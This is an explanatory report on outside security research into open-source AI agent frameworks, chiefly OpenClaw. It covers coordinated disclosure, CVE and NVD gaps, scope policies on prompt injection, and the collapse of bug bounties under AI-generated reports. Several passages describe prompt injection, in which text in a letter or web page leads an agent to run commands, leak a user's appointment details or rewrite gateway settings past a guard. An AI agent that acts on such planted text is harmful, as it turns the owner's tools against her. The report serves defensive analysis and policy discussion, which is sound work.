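# Outside security research on open-source AI agent frameworks: incentives, coverage and disclosure

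## Agent frameworks and the ordinary route of a vulnerability report

An AI agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), files, a web browser or a messaging account. A person can ask for something in ordinary words, and the model's output triggers actions on the computer. Many of the best-known frameworks are open source, so anyone can search the code for flaws, and people outside the projects found most of the flaws that are publicly known. This raises the questions of who checks software that gives a model this much access to someone's computer, and whether their findings give an accurate picture of how safe it is.

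The second question is hard to answer because a long list of known flaws may mean that the software is bad, or only that many people looked at it. A short list is ambiguous in the same way. The answer depends on coverage, meaning how much of a system somebody has examined, as distinct from the number of flaws found in it. It also depends on how a finding gets onto a public list, which involves more people than most users would guess.

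### One request, from message to reply

Most of this research concerns the framework OpenClaw. Suppose a woman has it on her laptop and messages it through the chat service Telegram to ask when her dentist's appointment is, adding that the appointment letter is in her downloads folder. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes the parts that such a message passes through.

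A message arrives at a channel, the adapter for one chat service. The adapter checks the sender against a list of permitted people and converts the message into a common format for all channels. Voice notes become text at this point, according to freeCodeCamp's tutorial *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*. The adapter then passes the message to the gateway, the central process that the other parts connect to. The gateway authenticates those connections, works out which conversation the message belongs to and puts it in a queue, because handling two messages from the same conversation at once could corrupt the conversation's state.

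Next, the agent runtime, which runs the loop around the model, assembles the model's input from standing instructions, certain files that it loads every time, and the conversation so far. The stored part of this input is the memory. Pogorelec (2026) reported at the end of August, in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, that OpenClaw 2.0 moved stored conversations into SQLite, a small database. The runtime then sends the full input through the model interface to a model, which may be a commercial one such as Claude or GPT or one that runs on the owner's hardware.

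The model only returns text, so it cannot open a file itself. Some of that text may be a tool call, a structured request for a particular tool. In Verdent's guide to the software, the model proposes an action and the runtime carries it out. The code that routes tool calls is called tool dispatch. For the dentist's letter, the first call is a plain file read, which the runtime does itself. But the letter is a scan, so the second call is for a command that extracts text from an image. Tool dispatch sends commands through the gateway to a privileged process on the laptop. There the command policy compares the command's text with a list of permitted commands and looks up any approvals before the command runs. If the sandbox is on, the command runs inside a container, a walled-off environment on the same machine. Otherwise it runs directly on the laptop. The runtime adds the output to the model's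 text and calls the model again. This time the model produces an answer, which the gateway returns to Telegram.

How much protection the command policy and the sandbox provide depends on the settings. OpenClaw documents that, by default, the sandbox is off and commands run on the host without asking for approval, because the intended user is one trusted person on their own machine. With these defaults, neither would have blocked anything in this example.

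Extensions add to what the model can do. A skill is a file of written instructions that the owner installs from a public registry called ClawHub or from a local folder. The runtime gives it the same trust as the owner's instructions. According to the freeCodeCamp tutorial, the model at first gets only the names, descriptions and file locations of skills, but Suwansathit and colleagues say the runtime loads the instruction files themselves. A Model Context Protocol server is a separate program that offers tools through a shared standard for connecting models to services.

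All of this reaches the model as text, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text where a model will read it, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. If a stranger had written the dentist's letter and included a line addressed to the assistant, the model would have received that line with the rest. Suwansathit and colleagues use a wider term, context manipulation, which also covers tampered memory and skill files. They stress that the attacker doesn't need to run any code, because the resulting tool calls look to the runtime like ones the owner wanted. OpenClaw called prompt injection an unsolved problem across the industry in the post announcing the project's current name.

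### OpenClaw and its neighbours

Peter Steinberger, a developer then working in Vienna, started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. By 26 August 2026, it had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 copies made by other users on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. GitHub calls OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the site's history. Stars are bookmarks that users add to projects that interest them. They measure attention and are a poor guide to how many people run the software, but attention draws finders, the people and companies who discover and report flaws.

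OpenClaw began on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a relay for WhatsApp messages, according to the recorded edits to the project's front page that Willison (2026) examined. It was called Clawdis for most of December and became Clawdbot on 4 January 2026. Later that month, it became Moltbot after lawyers for Anthropic, the maker of Claude, objected to the name, and then OpenClaw a few days later. The usual account includes only these last two renamings. The earlier names matter to anyone counting the project's flaws because they affect how vulnerability databases index them, as Gooding (2026) points out in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*.

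A non-profit foundation with a full-time team now runs OpenClaw, according to *Peter Steinberger*, the project's page of his posts. Steinberger also leads a team inside OpenAI. By his count, OpenClaw had received 1,309 security reports by the end of April 2026, which is the main reason so much of the evidence on this subject comes from it.

Four other frameworks come up often. LangChain is a library for building applications around a model. Langflow is a visual editor in which users draw such applications as connected boxes. Flowise is another visual builder, written for servers that run JavaScript. PraisonAI is a Python framework for having several agents work on a task together.

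### From private report to scanner

The finder of an ordinary flaw first reports it privately to the developer, then publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, and the period of secrecy is the embargo. In its documentation page *Security trust model*, OpenClaw asks finders to write to a security address and post nothing publicly until a fix exists, and offers them credit in return. GitHub also has a form for private reports, which any project on the site can switch on.

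Some finders work for money through bug bounties, which are programmes that pay for valid reports. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2025) describes two platforms that serve open-source projects. Huntr pays finders for reporting flaws and maintainers for fixing them. HackerOne manages reports for free but does not itself pay either party.

The next step is triage, in which a maintainer, one of the people who run the project and decide what goes into it, tries to reproduce the problem and judges whether it is a flaw. If it is, somebody writes a fix, the project releases a new version, and the maintainer publishes an advisory, the public notice of the flaw. *OpenClaw is Cooked*, a flyingpenguin blog post very critical of the project, reports gaps of zero to 13 days between fix and advisory for 39 OpenClaw advisories. An advisory therefore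 usually describes a flaw that has already been fixed, which people who see only the number of advisories tend to miss. Jerry Gamblin, a security engineer who built a public tracker of OpenClaw's advisories, added the fixed versions to it after other researchers told him that people could mistake the counts for unfixed flaws.

GitHub copies published advisories into a central database, where its staff review some of them. Only reviewed advisories trigger Dependabot, a service that alerts projects that depend on the affected software. In September 2023, Ayala and colleagues counted 14,588 reviewed advisories and 197,609 unreviewed ones, so about 7 percent had been reviewed. The proportion has hardly changed since. Gooding cites a 2026 analysis of more than 288,000 advisories, of which about 8 percent had been reviewed.

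A flaw may also get a CVE, the public identifier that scanners and security teams use to look up affected software. Only organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities can assign one. They include software makers, GitHub, some security companies, and MITRE, the American non-profit that operates the system. A maintainer who publishes an advisory on GitHub does not have to request a CVE, and many do not, because it means dealing with another organisation, formatting the details and waiting. Gooding writes that most of the security tools large organisations buy work from CVEs, so those tools may miss a flaw that has only a GitHub advisory. Gooding's employer, Socket, sells tools of this general kind, but Ayala and colleagues had already found the same gap in older data. They also found 47 flaws that had CVEs but were missing from the main American database. When they told MITRE, 12 of them were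 added immediately.

In February 2026, OpenClaw had published more than 200 advisories in about three weeks, most of them without CVEs. VulnCheck, a security company that can assign CVEs, asked the other numbering authorities to let it handle 170 of the advisories together. An OpenClaw maintainer told the company that GitHub advisories were fine for the time being. MITRE refused the request, saying that the procedure was for claiming a particular vulnerability and could not be used to claim a whole supplier. Josh Bressers of Anchore thought this pedantic when someone was offering to do the work. Alexandre Dulaunoy, who heads security research at CIRCL, asked why anyone needed a CVE for a flaw that already had a documented public advisory. Dulaunoy may well be right about how vulnerability reporting should develop, and Bressers largely agreed. But Bressers also sees many organisations ignore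 anything without a CVE, and for their users the missing number is a practical problem now.

The last institution on the route is the National Vulnerability Database, or NVD, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. It lists every CVE, and its analysts used to add details to each one, such as the exact products affected and a severity score. They could not keep up as submissions rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would add details only to CVEs that met certain priority criteria, and would no longer routinely score CVEs that the numbering authority had already scored.

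The loss of that second score is easy to underrate, as one small OpenClaw flaw shows. The software checks a secret token when other programs call it. In early versions, the time this check took leaked a little information about the token, so a patient attacker could in principle have worked it out. GCVE's *CVE-2026-28475* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists a named individual as the reporter and 15 February 2026 as the flaw's public date. VulnCheck reserved the CVE on 27 February and published it on 5 March. For those 18 days, a scanner that relied on CVEs would not have flagged the flaw to its users.

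A second entry, GCVE's *CVE-2026-28464* (2026), has a different reporter but an almost identical description and the same code fix. Most likely, two people found the same flaw and it received two CVE numbers. Both entries are scored with CVSS, the standard scale of severity from 0 to 10. The scorer answers fixed questions about whether an attacker can attack over the network, how hard the attack is, whether it needs an account or a user's help, and how badly it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns the answers into one figure for ease of attack and another for harm. For a flaw like this one, it adds the two and rounds up.

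| CVE | Who scored it | Ease of attack | Harm | Score (CVSS 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-28475 | VulnCheck | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4.8, medium |
| CVE-2026-28475 | NVD | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.7, low |
| CVE-2026-28464 | VulnCheck | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.9, medium |
| CVE-2026-28464 | NVD | 3.9 | 3.6 | 7.5, high |

If the two CVE numbers describe one flaw, the NVD's own analysts rated it low under one and high under the other. For the low rating, they judged the attack hard and the loss of confidentiality slight. For the high rating, they judged the attack easy and the loss serious. One example cannot establish how common such disagreements are, but it does show that a CVSS score depends on the judgement of whoever assigns it. Under NIST's new rules, fewer flaws will receive a second judgement to compare with the first.

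The user sees the result through a scanner, which compares the software on a machine with a database of known flaws and lists the matches. *openclaw@2026.2.15 vulnerabilities*, a page in Snyk's database for a version from February 2026, gives each flaw's name, a letter for its severity and the range of versions it affects. It doesn't show the embargo, the triage or the argument over the score.

### Outside research and the developer's own testing

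That route begins with a report, and reports come mostly from outside the project. Outside researchers are companies, academics and independent researchers who do not answer to the project, and some use automated systems to find flaws. They choose what to examine and usually want public credit for what they find. AISLE, a security company with such a system, says it was the source of 15 of the first 73 OpenClaw advisories.

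The developer's own testing leaves much less of a public record. OpenClaw runs several programs that check proposed changes for errors before anyone merges them. A flaw caught then never reaches a released version, so it needs no advisory. The public lists are therefore heavily skewed towards flaws that outsiders found after release. If outsiders had ignored both projects, one that tested itself thoroughly could look the same on these lists as one that hardly tested itself.

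Audits done by agreement with maintainers fall between outside and in-house research. Under OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a programme for securing open-source software, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits work with maintainers from the start and help write the fixes. Their audit of OpenClaw confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The engineers came from outside the project, but OpenAI employs OpenClaw's founder.

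People also move from outside security work into roles within a project. Vincent Koc, now the foundation's chief architect, told GitHub that Steinberger ignored him at first, and that he took up security work on OpenClaw to get Steinberger's attention.

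## What counts as a vulnerability in an agent

A maintainer who receives a report must first decide whether it describes a flaw. For most software this is fairly easy, because a program that lets a stranger's text trigger commands is plainly broken. But agent frameworks are designed to run commands, so showing that one ran a command does not by itself show that anything went wrong.

The woman who asked OpenClaw about her dentist's appointment could run into three kinds of problem. If her gateway failed to check a password, a stranger could connect to it. That would be a conventional flaw, which any networked program could have, with or without a model. If a line in the letter led the model to request a command, and the framework ran it although her settings should have blocked it, that would be an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability, because an attacker could exploit it only if the model took part.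 If she told the agent to empty her downloads folder and it deleted the letter with everything else, she would lose the letter even though the software did exactly what its developers intended.

Almost everyone would agree that the password failure is a flaw. People disagree about what to call it when a line in a letter leads the agent to do something harmful that its settings allow.

### Flaws that need a model

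*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability as one "triggered by the action of LLMs". A flaw that an attacker could exploit without the model doing anything does not count. The paper describes three forms. In the first, the model writes something that other software then runs, such as code or a database query. In the second, the model makes a decision that affects security, by choosing a tool or filling in the details of a tool call. In the third, software handles the model's output carelessly, for instance by displaying it in a web page without removing active content.

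Many flaws in AI software fail this test. One example is a flaw in Transformers, a widely used library for language models, where opening a malicious model file could run an attacker's code. The attack doesn't require the model to generate any text, and programmers knew about unsafe file loading long before language models existed.

To find out how common model-dependent flaws are, Ma and colleagues took the 230 open-source components that the bounty platform huntr lists as targets and collected the flaws that three public databases recorded for them between 2023 and 2025. Removing duplicates left 2,888 flaws. Database entries don't reliably record whether a model was involved, so five security researchers each labelled every flaw by hand, independently, then discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. They judged that 2,772 of the flaws had nothing to do with language models.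 Another 75 were in software built around a model but did not depend on the model, and the remaining 41, or 1.4 percent of the total, did.

The percentage depends heavily on the denominator, since the 41 flaws make up 35 percent of the 116 with any connection to language models. The reviewers also excluded unclear cases, which lowers the count. The source of the data lowers it too, because a developer who rejects reports of prompt injection will seldom publish an advisory about it. The data also stop before January 2026, when OpenClaw's reports began to arrive.

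Ma and colleagues report a similar result for an earlier dataset, LLMSCBench, in which only 11 of 1,229 flaws, or 0.9 percent, needed a model. But the dataset goes back to 2008, before large language models existed, so its oldest flaws could not have needed one. Both counts still support the conclusion that most recorded flaws in AI software are conventional ones that someone with ordinary security skills could find.

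The 41 rare vulnerabilities tend to be serious, with 51.2 percent rated critical, the highest severity level. In 20 of the 41, the software ran code or expressions that the model had written. This probably explains much of the severity, because an attacker who can run code on a machine can usually do much else there. Another seven involved database queries, and seven involved tool calls. The tool-call cases are the closest to what worries people about OpenClaw, but seven are too few to say much about them.

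Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI tools could repair the flaws, using 20 combinations of tool and model. On average, these repaired about 26 percent of the flaws that needed a model and about 37 percent of the 75 that did not. One failed repair was for a flaw in LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data, where a query written by the model could create files on the machine. The automated repair blocked any query that contained certain words, including harmless ones. The developers' own patch left the model alone and put the protection in ordinary code behind it, making the database reject the dangerous operation however the query was worded.

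### OpenClaw's scope policy

OpenClaw's maintainers similarly accept reports that show a failure in the code around the model, and usually reject those that show only that someone fooled the model.

The OpenClaw maintainers' policy depends on trust boundaries, which are lines in a system that no one should be able to cross without permission. OpenClaw draws one around each gateway. Inside it is either the operator, who runs the gateway, or a team whose members trust one another. Everyone allowed to message an agent shares the use of its tools. The maintainers therefore regard it as expected if one colleague reads another's conversations through a shared gateway. They advise people who don't trust each other to run separate gateways.

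The maintainers trust the model less because they assume that outside text can manipulate it. For protection, they rely on login checks, tool policies, the sandbox and command approvals. A report of prompt injection is therefore valid only if the attacker uses the injection to get past one of those protections. The agent runs commands without approval by default, and the maintainers do not count this as a flaw.

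On OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger describes the policy as a triage tool that gives maintainers "something concrete to point at when closing bad reports". He considers a report worthless if it shows only that the agent runs commands, that plugins execute code or that a dangerous optional mode is dangerous. He has a similar complaint about the academic paper *Agents of Chaos*, which he says tested agents with the guardrails off.

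Mirrored copies of OpenClaw's repository show that the wording of its *Security Policy* (2026) has changed several times in 2026. The list of exclusions dates from 30 January. Its shortest surviving version excluded only three things: exposing the software to the public internet, using it in ways the documentation advises against, and "Prompt injection attacks". The maintainers soon added sections on shared gateways, memory files and plugins, but still excluded prompt injection without qualification.

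A later edit, titled *docs(security): clarify shared-agent trust boundaries*, changed the exclusion to "Prompt-injection-only attacks" and defined these as attacks that don't bypass a policy, login check or sandbox. It also added that the model is "not a trusted principal", meaning that the system should not rely on it as it would on the operator. The edit probably dates from late February, because OpenClaw's notes for version 2026.2.24 mention clarifying the same trust model.

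Read literally, the old wording would have excluded even a report of prompt injection that led to a sandbox escape. The maintainers may never have applied it that way. Before the edit, the same file already contained a list of common false positives, whose entry on prompt injection used the narrower condition.

By March, OpenClaw's *Security Policy* also covered trusted plugins. Installing a plugin gives it the same trust as any other code on the machine, so a finder who shows an installed plugin misbehaving must also show that it got past some protection. The definition of the operator changed more slowly. In May, OpenClaw still described a single-user assistant, but by July it had widened this to teams whose members trust each other and listed group chats as a supported use.

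Finders who read the project's trust page would have formed a different impression, because OpenClaw wrote there that "Nothing is out of scope" and named prompt injection and third-party plugins among the risks. Early versions of the policy sent finders to this page for full reporting instructions. But the trust page sets out what a planned review of the whole system would examine, while the policy is for sorting individual reports. A threat model lists what could go wrong, whether or not there is a particular bug to report. In February, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, drew up a threat model of OpenClaw and rated gradual manipulation of the language model over a long conversation as a high threat.

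The trust page conflicts with the current documentation on one point. It describes OpenClaw as refusing, by default, commands that are not on the permitted list until the owner approves them. The current default is to run them. If a developer defends software by saying it behaved as intended, it matters that users can find out what behaviour was intended.

### When prompt injection does count

OpenClaw's maintainers have accepted several reports that involve prompt injection. The clearest example is a flaw in a tool that lets the agent change the gateway's settings. A guard was supposed to stop the model from changing sensitive settings, but it relied on a list of forbidden ones that developers maintained by hand, and they had not added some newer settings. A manipulated model could therefore make lasting changes to how commands ran or where credentials went. According to GitHub Advisory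 Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the maintainers replaced the list with a short list of permitted changes and rated the flaw high severity. They reasoned that the guard was an explicit boundary between model and operator, so getting past it was a real failure. A late April entry in the GitHub Advisory Database (2026) covers an earlier flaw in the same guard, rated medium severity.

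In other accepted reports, the framework gave outside text more authority than it should have. One GitHub Advisory Database entry describes OpenClaw passing output from background tasks to the model as trusted system messages. *CVE-2026-24764*, an entry published by Croatia's national computer emergency team (CERT.hr), describes how OpenClaw could copy a Slack channel's topic line into the model's standing instructions. The model would then give that text more weight than an ordinary message.

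The topic-line flaw scored 3.7 (low), while a similar mistake with the name of the current folder scored 8.6 (high) in the GitHub Advisory Database. The scores come from different versions of CVSS, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, it is odd that the flaw requiring local access scored higher than the one open to attack over a network.

These cases make the policy easier to defend than its critics sometimes admit. The maintainers want to know which protection failed, and in each of these cases the failed protection could be identified. They do not dismiss a report just because a model was involved.

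### The argument for the exclusion

The reasoning behind the exclusion has four premises:

1. A language model cannot reliably tell its owner's instructions from other text that it reads.
2. The developer of a framework cannot repair this, and should build the framework on the assumption that an attacker may control the model.
3. A framework has a vulnerability only if someone can get past a protection that it is supposed to provide.
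4. Prompt injection alone gets past no such protection, because the manipulated model does only what the owner's settings already allow.

It follows that prompt injection alone is not a vulnerability in the framework, whatever it may reveal about the model.

The evidence for the first premise is good. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, attributes this to the lack of a built-in way to identify who wrote each part of a model's input. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews the defences, including training models to rank instructions and marking untrusted text with special symbols, and concludes that they reduce the risk without removing it. It also cites a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which attacks on an agent built on GPT-4 succeeded about a quarter of the time. GPT-4 is several generations old, so that figure is a poor guide to current models. The premise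 holds as long as the failure rate stays above zero, because an attacker can keep trying.

Researchers who design defences often start from the second premise. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses a formal threat model in which the attacker decides when the model obeys, and the model may act on any text it has read, using anything in the agent's memory, including secrets. A defence that holds under those conditions doesn't depend on the model's judgement. For the same reason, OpenClaw's documentation tells owners to decide who may talk to the agent and where it may act before they think about the model.

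The third premise is harder to accept because it judges a framework against its developer's own promises, so a developer who promises less will have fewer vulnerabilities by definition. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) defines a vulnerability much more broadly, as any weakness in a system's design, implementation, integration or operation that someone can exploit or trigger by accident. An unsafe default setting would qualify. But by that standard nearly every useful agent is vulnerable all the time, and a maintainer with a queue of reports would have no way to sort them.

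The fourth premise depends on the settings. With the sandbox off and no approvals required, an attacker who controls the model has few protections to get past, and most of the damage they could do counts as permitted behaviour. An owner who turns the sandbox on gets a stronger promise, and a sandbox escape is then a valid report. Under this policy, the least protected installations therefore produce the fewest reportable flaws. This does not make the argument invalid, but it means a rejected report is not evidence of safety.

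### The reply

The opposing view, which Piao, Li and Woods (2025) describe in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* as an outcome-oriented perspective, starts with the harm to the person affected. The mechanism of a failure matters less than whether it violates a security property. On this view, if a command leaks private data, the leak is a vulnerability whether the attacker tampered with a database query or with a prompt. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) takes a similar view of testing, holding that both the model and its behaviour within the larger system need to be secure.

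Applied to OpenClaw, the reply is roughly that the owner gave the agent permission to act for her, and whoever wrote a web page then got it to act for them, though she had never given that person permission to do anything. If a trust boundary is a line no one should be able to cross without permission, that person crossed one. OpenClaw's maintainers can answer that the permission belongs to the agent, and that the owner granted it. But permission to send messages on her behalf does not naturally extend to everyone whose text the agent reads, and few owners would understand it that way.

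The reply is less convincing on how to fix the problem, because an advisory normally tells users to install a fixed version, and nobody can release a version in which the model is immune to manipulation. Taken far enough, the reply would also count every harmful thing an agent does at an outsider's suggestion as a vulnerability, including things that no reasonable design could prevent. Its defenders can point out that developers choose the defaults and could change them. That is a fair criticism of a design, but judging it means weighing cost and convenience, which a maintainer cannot do by reproducing a bug.

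### Three cases

OpenClaw's maintainers close reports about an agent running a command that its owner asked for. The *Security Policy* gives the example of an owner who exports a conversation to a location of her choice, which writes a file to the computer. The reply gives the maintainers no reason to keep such reports open, because only the owner decided anything, even if the command was a mistake. Only the wider definition might cover a mistaken command, since it includes weaknesses that people trigger by accident. Both sides would call it a vulnerability if the owner approved one command and another one ran. In version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw fixed faults of this sort, in which the text on the approval request could misrepresent the command.

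A malicious extension is harder to classify. Suppose the owner installs a plugin that secretly copies her files to a stranger. A plugin is code that runs with the same rights as OpenClaw itself, so it can do this without involving the model. Under the policy, this is not a flaw in OpenClaw unless the plugin loaded without permission or got past some other protection. The owner suffered real harm that she never agreed to, but the harm alone doesn't show which software needs fixing. Most people would call the plugin malware and want it removed from wherever she found it. If she found it on ClawHub, OpenClaw is responsible for removing it, because it operates that registry.

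A malicious skill is harder to classify because it consists of instructions that do nothing until the model follows them. Its effects resemble those of prompt injection, but the owner chose to install it, as she would a plugin. By the policy's logic, that choice should determine whether it counts as a vulnerability.

The maintainers have sometimes found it hard to decide what counts as a vulnerability. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25454* (2026) reproduces an OpenClaw advisory about a function that lets plugins run commands. According to the advisory, plugins already had the same rights as OpenClaw, so the function crossed no further boundary. The advisory still credits a finder and carries a medium score of 6.9. One of its listed remedies is to document the behaviour, with a new sentence in the security policy clarifying that such functions are not a sandbox.

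The two sides first disagree over a web page that causes an agent to send a message. The agent's owner asks for a summary of the page, and text on it leads the model to send her appointment details to a stranger. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent with the messaging tool can by default send messages across conversations and chat services. The attacker hasn't bypassed any setting, so the maintainers could close the report as prompt injection only. If the owner had restricted messages to the current conversation and this one had still gone out, the report would be valid. The reply treats the two cases alike because the same stranger gets the same information.

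The reply better describes what happened to her. A stranger controlled her agent, and she can hardly be said to have permitted this by leaving a default unchanged. OpenClaw better describes what a maintainer can do about the report, because "the model believed a web page" does not identify any code to change. A finder would do better to argue that messages to new recipients should need confirmation, and to propose that change. The maintainers ask for code contributions in the same policy that excludes the report.

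### What AI companies accept

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty programme for safety problems in its own products, separate from its existing security programme. It accepts reports of an outsider's text hijacking a user's agent and making it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The finder does not have to show that this meets the criteria for a security vulnerability. The attack must work at least half the time, which allows for a model responding differently to the same text on each attempt. If one of OpenAI's own agents had sent the message about the dentist's appointment, a finder could have reported it there, though a reward would not guarantee a public notice.

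Most companies had not gone nearly as far when Piao and colleagues surveyed them. They took 264 companies with substantial AI products from lists by the market analysts Gartner, and looked for each company's rules on reporting flaws, with data up to August 2025. They found that 96 companies, or 36 percent, had no public channel for reports at all. Only 48, or 18 percent, mentioned AI risks in their policies. Piao and colleagues then counted how often these policies placed each type of problem in or out of scope:

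| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are based on few mentions. The 71 percent for prompt injection is 10 of 14 mentions, so at most 10 of the 264 companies, or under 4 percent, explicitly invited such reports. The figure for jailbreaking is 3 of 11. The survey also covered companies with commercial products before OpenClaw existed, and volunteer projects may well behave differently.

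Jailbreaking usually means getting a model to break its safety rules. It overlaps with prompt injection, and the same weakness in the model may be behind both, but companies treat the two differently. One reason Google gave for rejecting jailbreaks is that they affect only the user's own session. With prompt injection, the victim is often someone other than the attacker. Companies seem to care a good deal about who is harmed and whether that person consented, which is close to the idea of a trust boundary. They were also most willing to accept problems that their policies defined by the security goal at stake, such as access to data. They accepted 29 of 32 mentions of that kind.

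Piao and colleagues also recorded companies' reasons for exclusions. Eight required more evidence of actual impact, and seven argued that the behaviour was expected, much as OpenClaw does. Five objected that the problem did not occur reliably, and two said they could not patch it.

A finder can infer little from a policy that doesn't mention AI about whether the company will treat a flaw in its agent as a vulnerability. Another 115 companies had a channel for reports but had not updated their policies to address AI. One was Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor has nevertheless patched a flaw that let an attacker run code on a user's machine through prompt injection.

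## Bug bounties and the cost of checking reports

Even under a clear policy, a maintainer has to read each report, and often try the attack, before rejecting it. A bug bounty pays the finder of a valid flaw for searching and reporting privately, but it does not pay for checking reports. That work falls to the developer's staff, the platform that runs the bounty or, in many open-source projects, volunteers.

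AI tools have sped up writing reports much more than checking them. Suppose a project pays $500 for a valid flaw, and a report has a one in twenty chance of being valid. The finder earns an average of $25 per report, which is poor pay for two days' work but good pay for ten minutes with an AI tool. The maintainer still has to check an average of 20 such reports to find one flaw. Even if every finder is honest, the maintainer can end up with far more work than before.

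### Huntr

The platform huntr came closest to offering bounties for agent frameworks in general. It once covered all kinds of open-source software, but after the security company Protect AI bought it in mid-2023, it concentrated on AI and machine-learning projects and paid larger bounties than it had for other software. Ma and colleagues drew their count of model-dependent flaws from huntr's targets, which included LlamaIndex.

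Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, describe how huntr handled a report. A maintainer or a huntr administrator decided whether the report was valid, and huntr paid the finder if it was. If the finder had not supplied a fix, huntr also paid the maintainer for writing one. Because huntr paid maintainers only for fixes, they earned nothing for the time they spent checking invalid reports.

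Ayala and Garcia collected 6,427 huntr reports. Those on AI software date from September 2023 to February 2025, and those on other software from the two years before. The results are preliminary, and the programme has since closed.

Reviews of the AI reports took 85.7 days on average. About 3 percent finished within a month, and 81.5 percent took between one and three months. The average is close to the 90 days that companies commonly allow for a review, so reviewers may have left many reports until a deadline approached, though Ayala and Garcia did not test this.

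Of the AI flaws with a severity rating, 49.5 percent remained unfixed after disclosure, compared with 0.3 percent of the flaws in other software. Ayala and Garcia take this as a sign that AI flaws are harder to fix. That may be part of the reason, but the flaws in other software come from huntr's earlier years. If huntr published most reports in those years only once a fix existed, nearly every published flaw would have had a fix, however hard it was to write.

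Users also had trouble learning about the AI flaws. Of the flaws with a CVE, 44.4 percent were missing from the National Vulnerability Database, partly because NIST, which runs the database, had fallen behind in 2024. A scanner relying on the database could not have flagged the missing flaws, including findings Huntr had paid for.

In July 2025, another security company, Palo Alto Networks, bought huntr to strengthen its own AI security product. In an FAQ about the changes that followed, huntr set 30 June 2026 as the last day for reports on open-source software and 31 July as the day it would lock all the remaining ones. Reports it had not finished processing by then would stay private, and their finders would receive nothing. Huntr promised to process as many as it could, but at the average review time that Ayala and Garcia measured, a report sent after about 6 May would have missed the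 deadline.

The secrecy keeps details of unfixed flaws from attackers. It also leaves users without an advisory or a CVE, and nobody outside huntr can tell how many such reports there are. Finders and maintainers could download their old reports until 30 August, so maintainers who did could still have used them.

Huntr cited the burden on maintainers as a major reason for the change. It now runs contests in which people attack an AI agent in an environment that huntr controls. Each contest sets objectives, and huntr awards cash prizes based on leaderboards of successful attacks. Entrants no longer write long reports with steps for reproducing a flaw, because the attack either achieves the objective or fails. A separate programme for flaws in model file formats still accepts ordinary reports.

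Contests greatly reduce the work of checking submissions, but a successful attack on a contest agent may teach Palo Alto Networks a lot about how agents fail without revealing any particular flaw in LangChain or Flowise. Under Huntr's *Participation Terms*, entrants assign their rights in a submission to the company and may not disclose it to third parties. They may still use it for non-commercial research and teaching, though it is hard to see how a researcher could publish on those terms. The company may pass a submission on to a project's maintainers but does not have to.

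### Other bounties that stopped

Curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, is the best-known project to end its bug bounty. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the programme, which began in April 2019, would stop on 31 January. He estimated that fewer than 5 percent of 2025 reports were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. The project said the money gave finders "too strong incentives" to invent problems, in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

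The curl project moved its reporting to GitHub at the same time, but found GitHub's tools inadequate and returned to HackerOne on 1 March. It did not bring back the bounty (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

A few weeks later, the Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking submissions while HackerOne, which administered it, considered better ways of handling open-source security. The program was funded by large software companies and had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, or a little over $100,000 a year, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026). Finders received 80 percent of the money, and the rest supported fixes. Some projects lost their own bounties because of the pause, including Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript on servers, which had taken part since 2016. Its developers said in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due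 to Loss of Funding* that the decision had not been theirs.

As a first step, Google's bounty program for open-source software began requiring stronger proof in March 2026, because many AI-generated reports made up how to trigger a flaw or described bugs that hardly mattered for security. The Google statement quoted in CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) was about the standard of proof, although the article presented the change as a refusal to accept AI-generated reports.

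Google paused its open-source bug bounty on 1 October. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). The programme had offered between $100 and $31,337 per flaw since August 2022. Google still accepts reports of supply-chain problems, which could let an attacker tamper with software before it reaches users. It expects to give an update on a new format in early 2027. Until then, it is directing researchers to its other bounties and to a programme that pays for patches.

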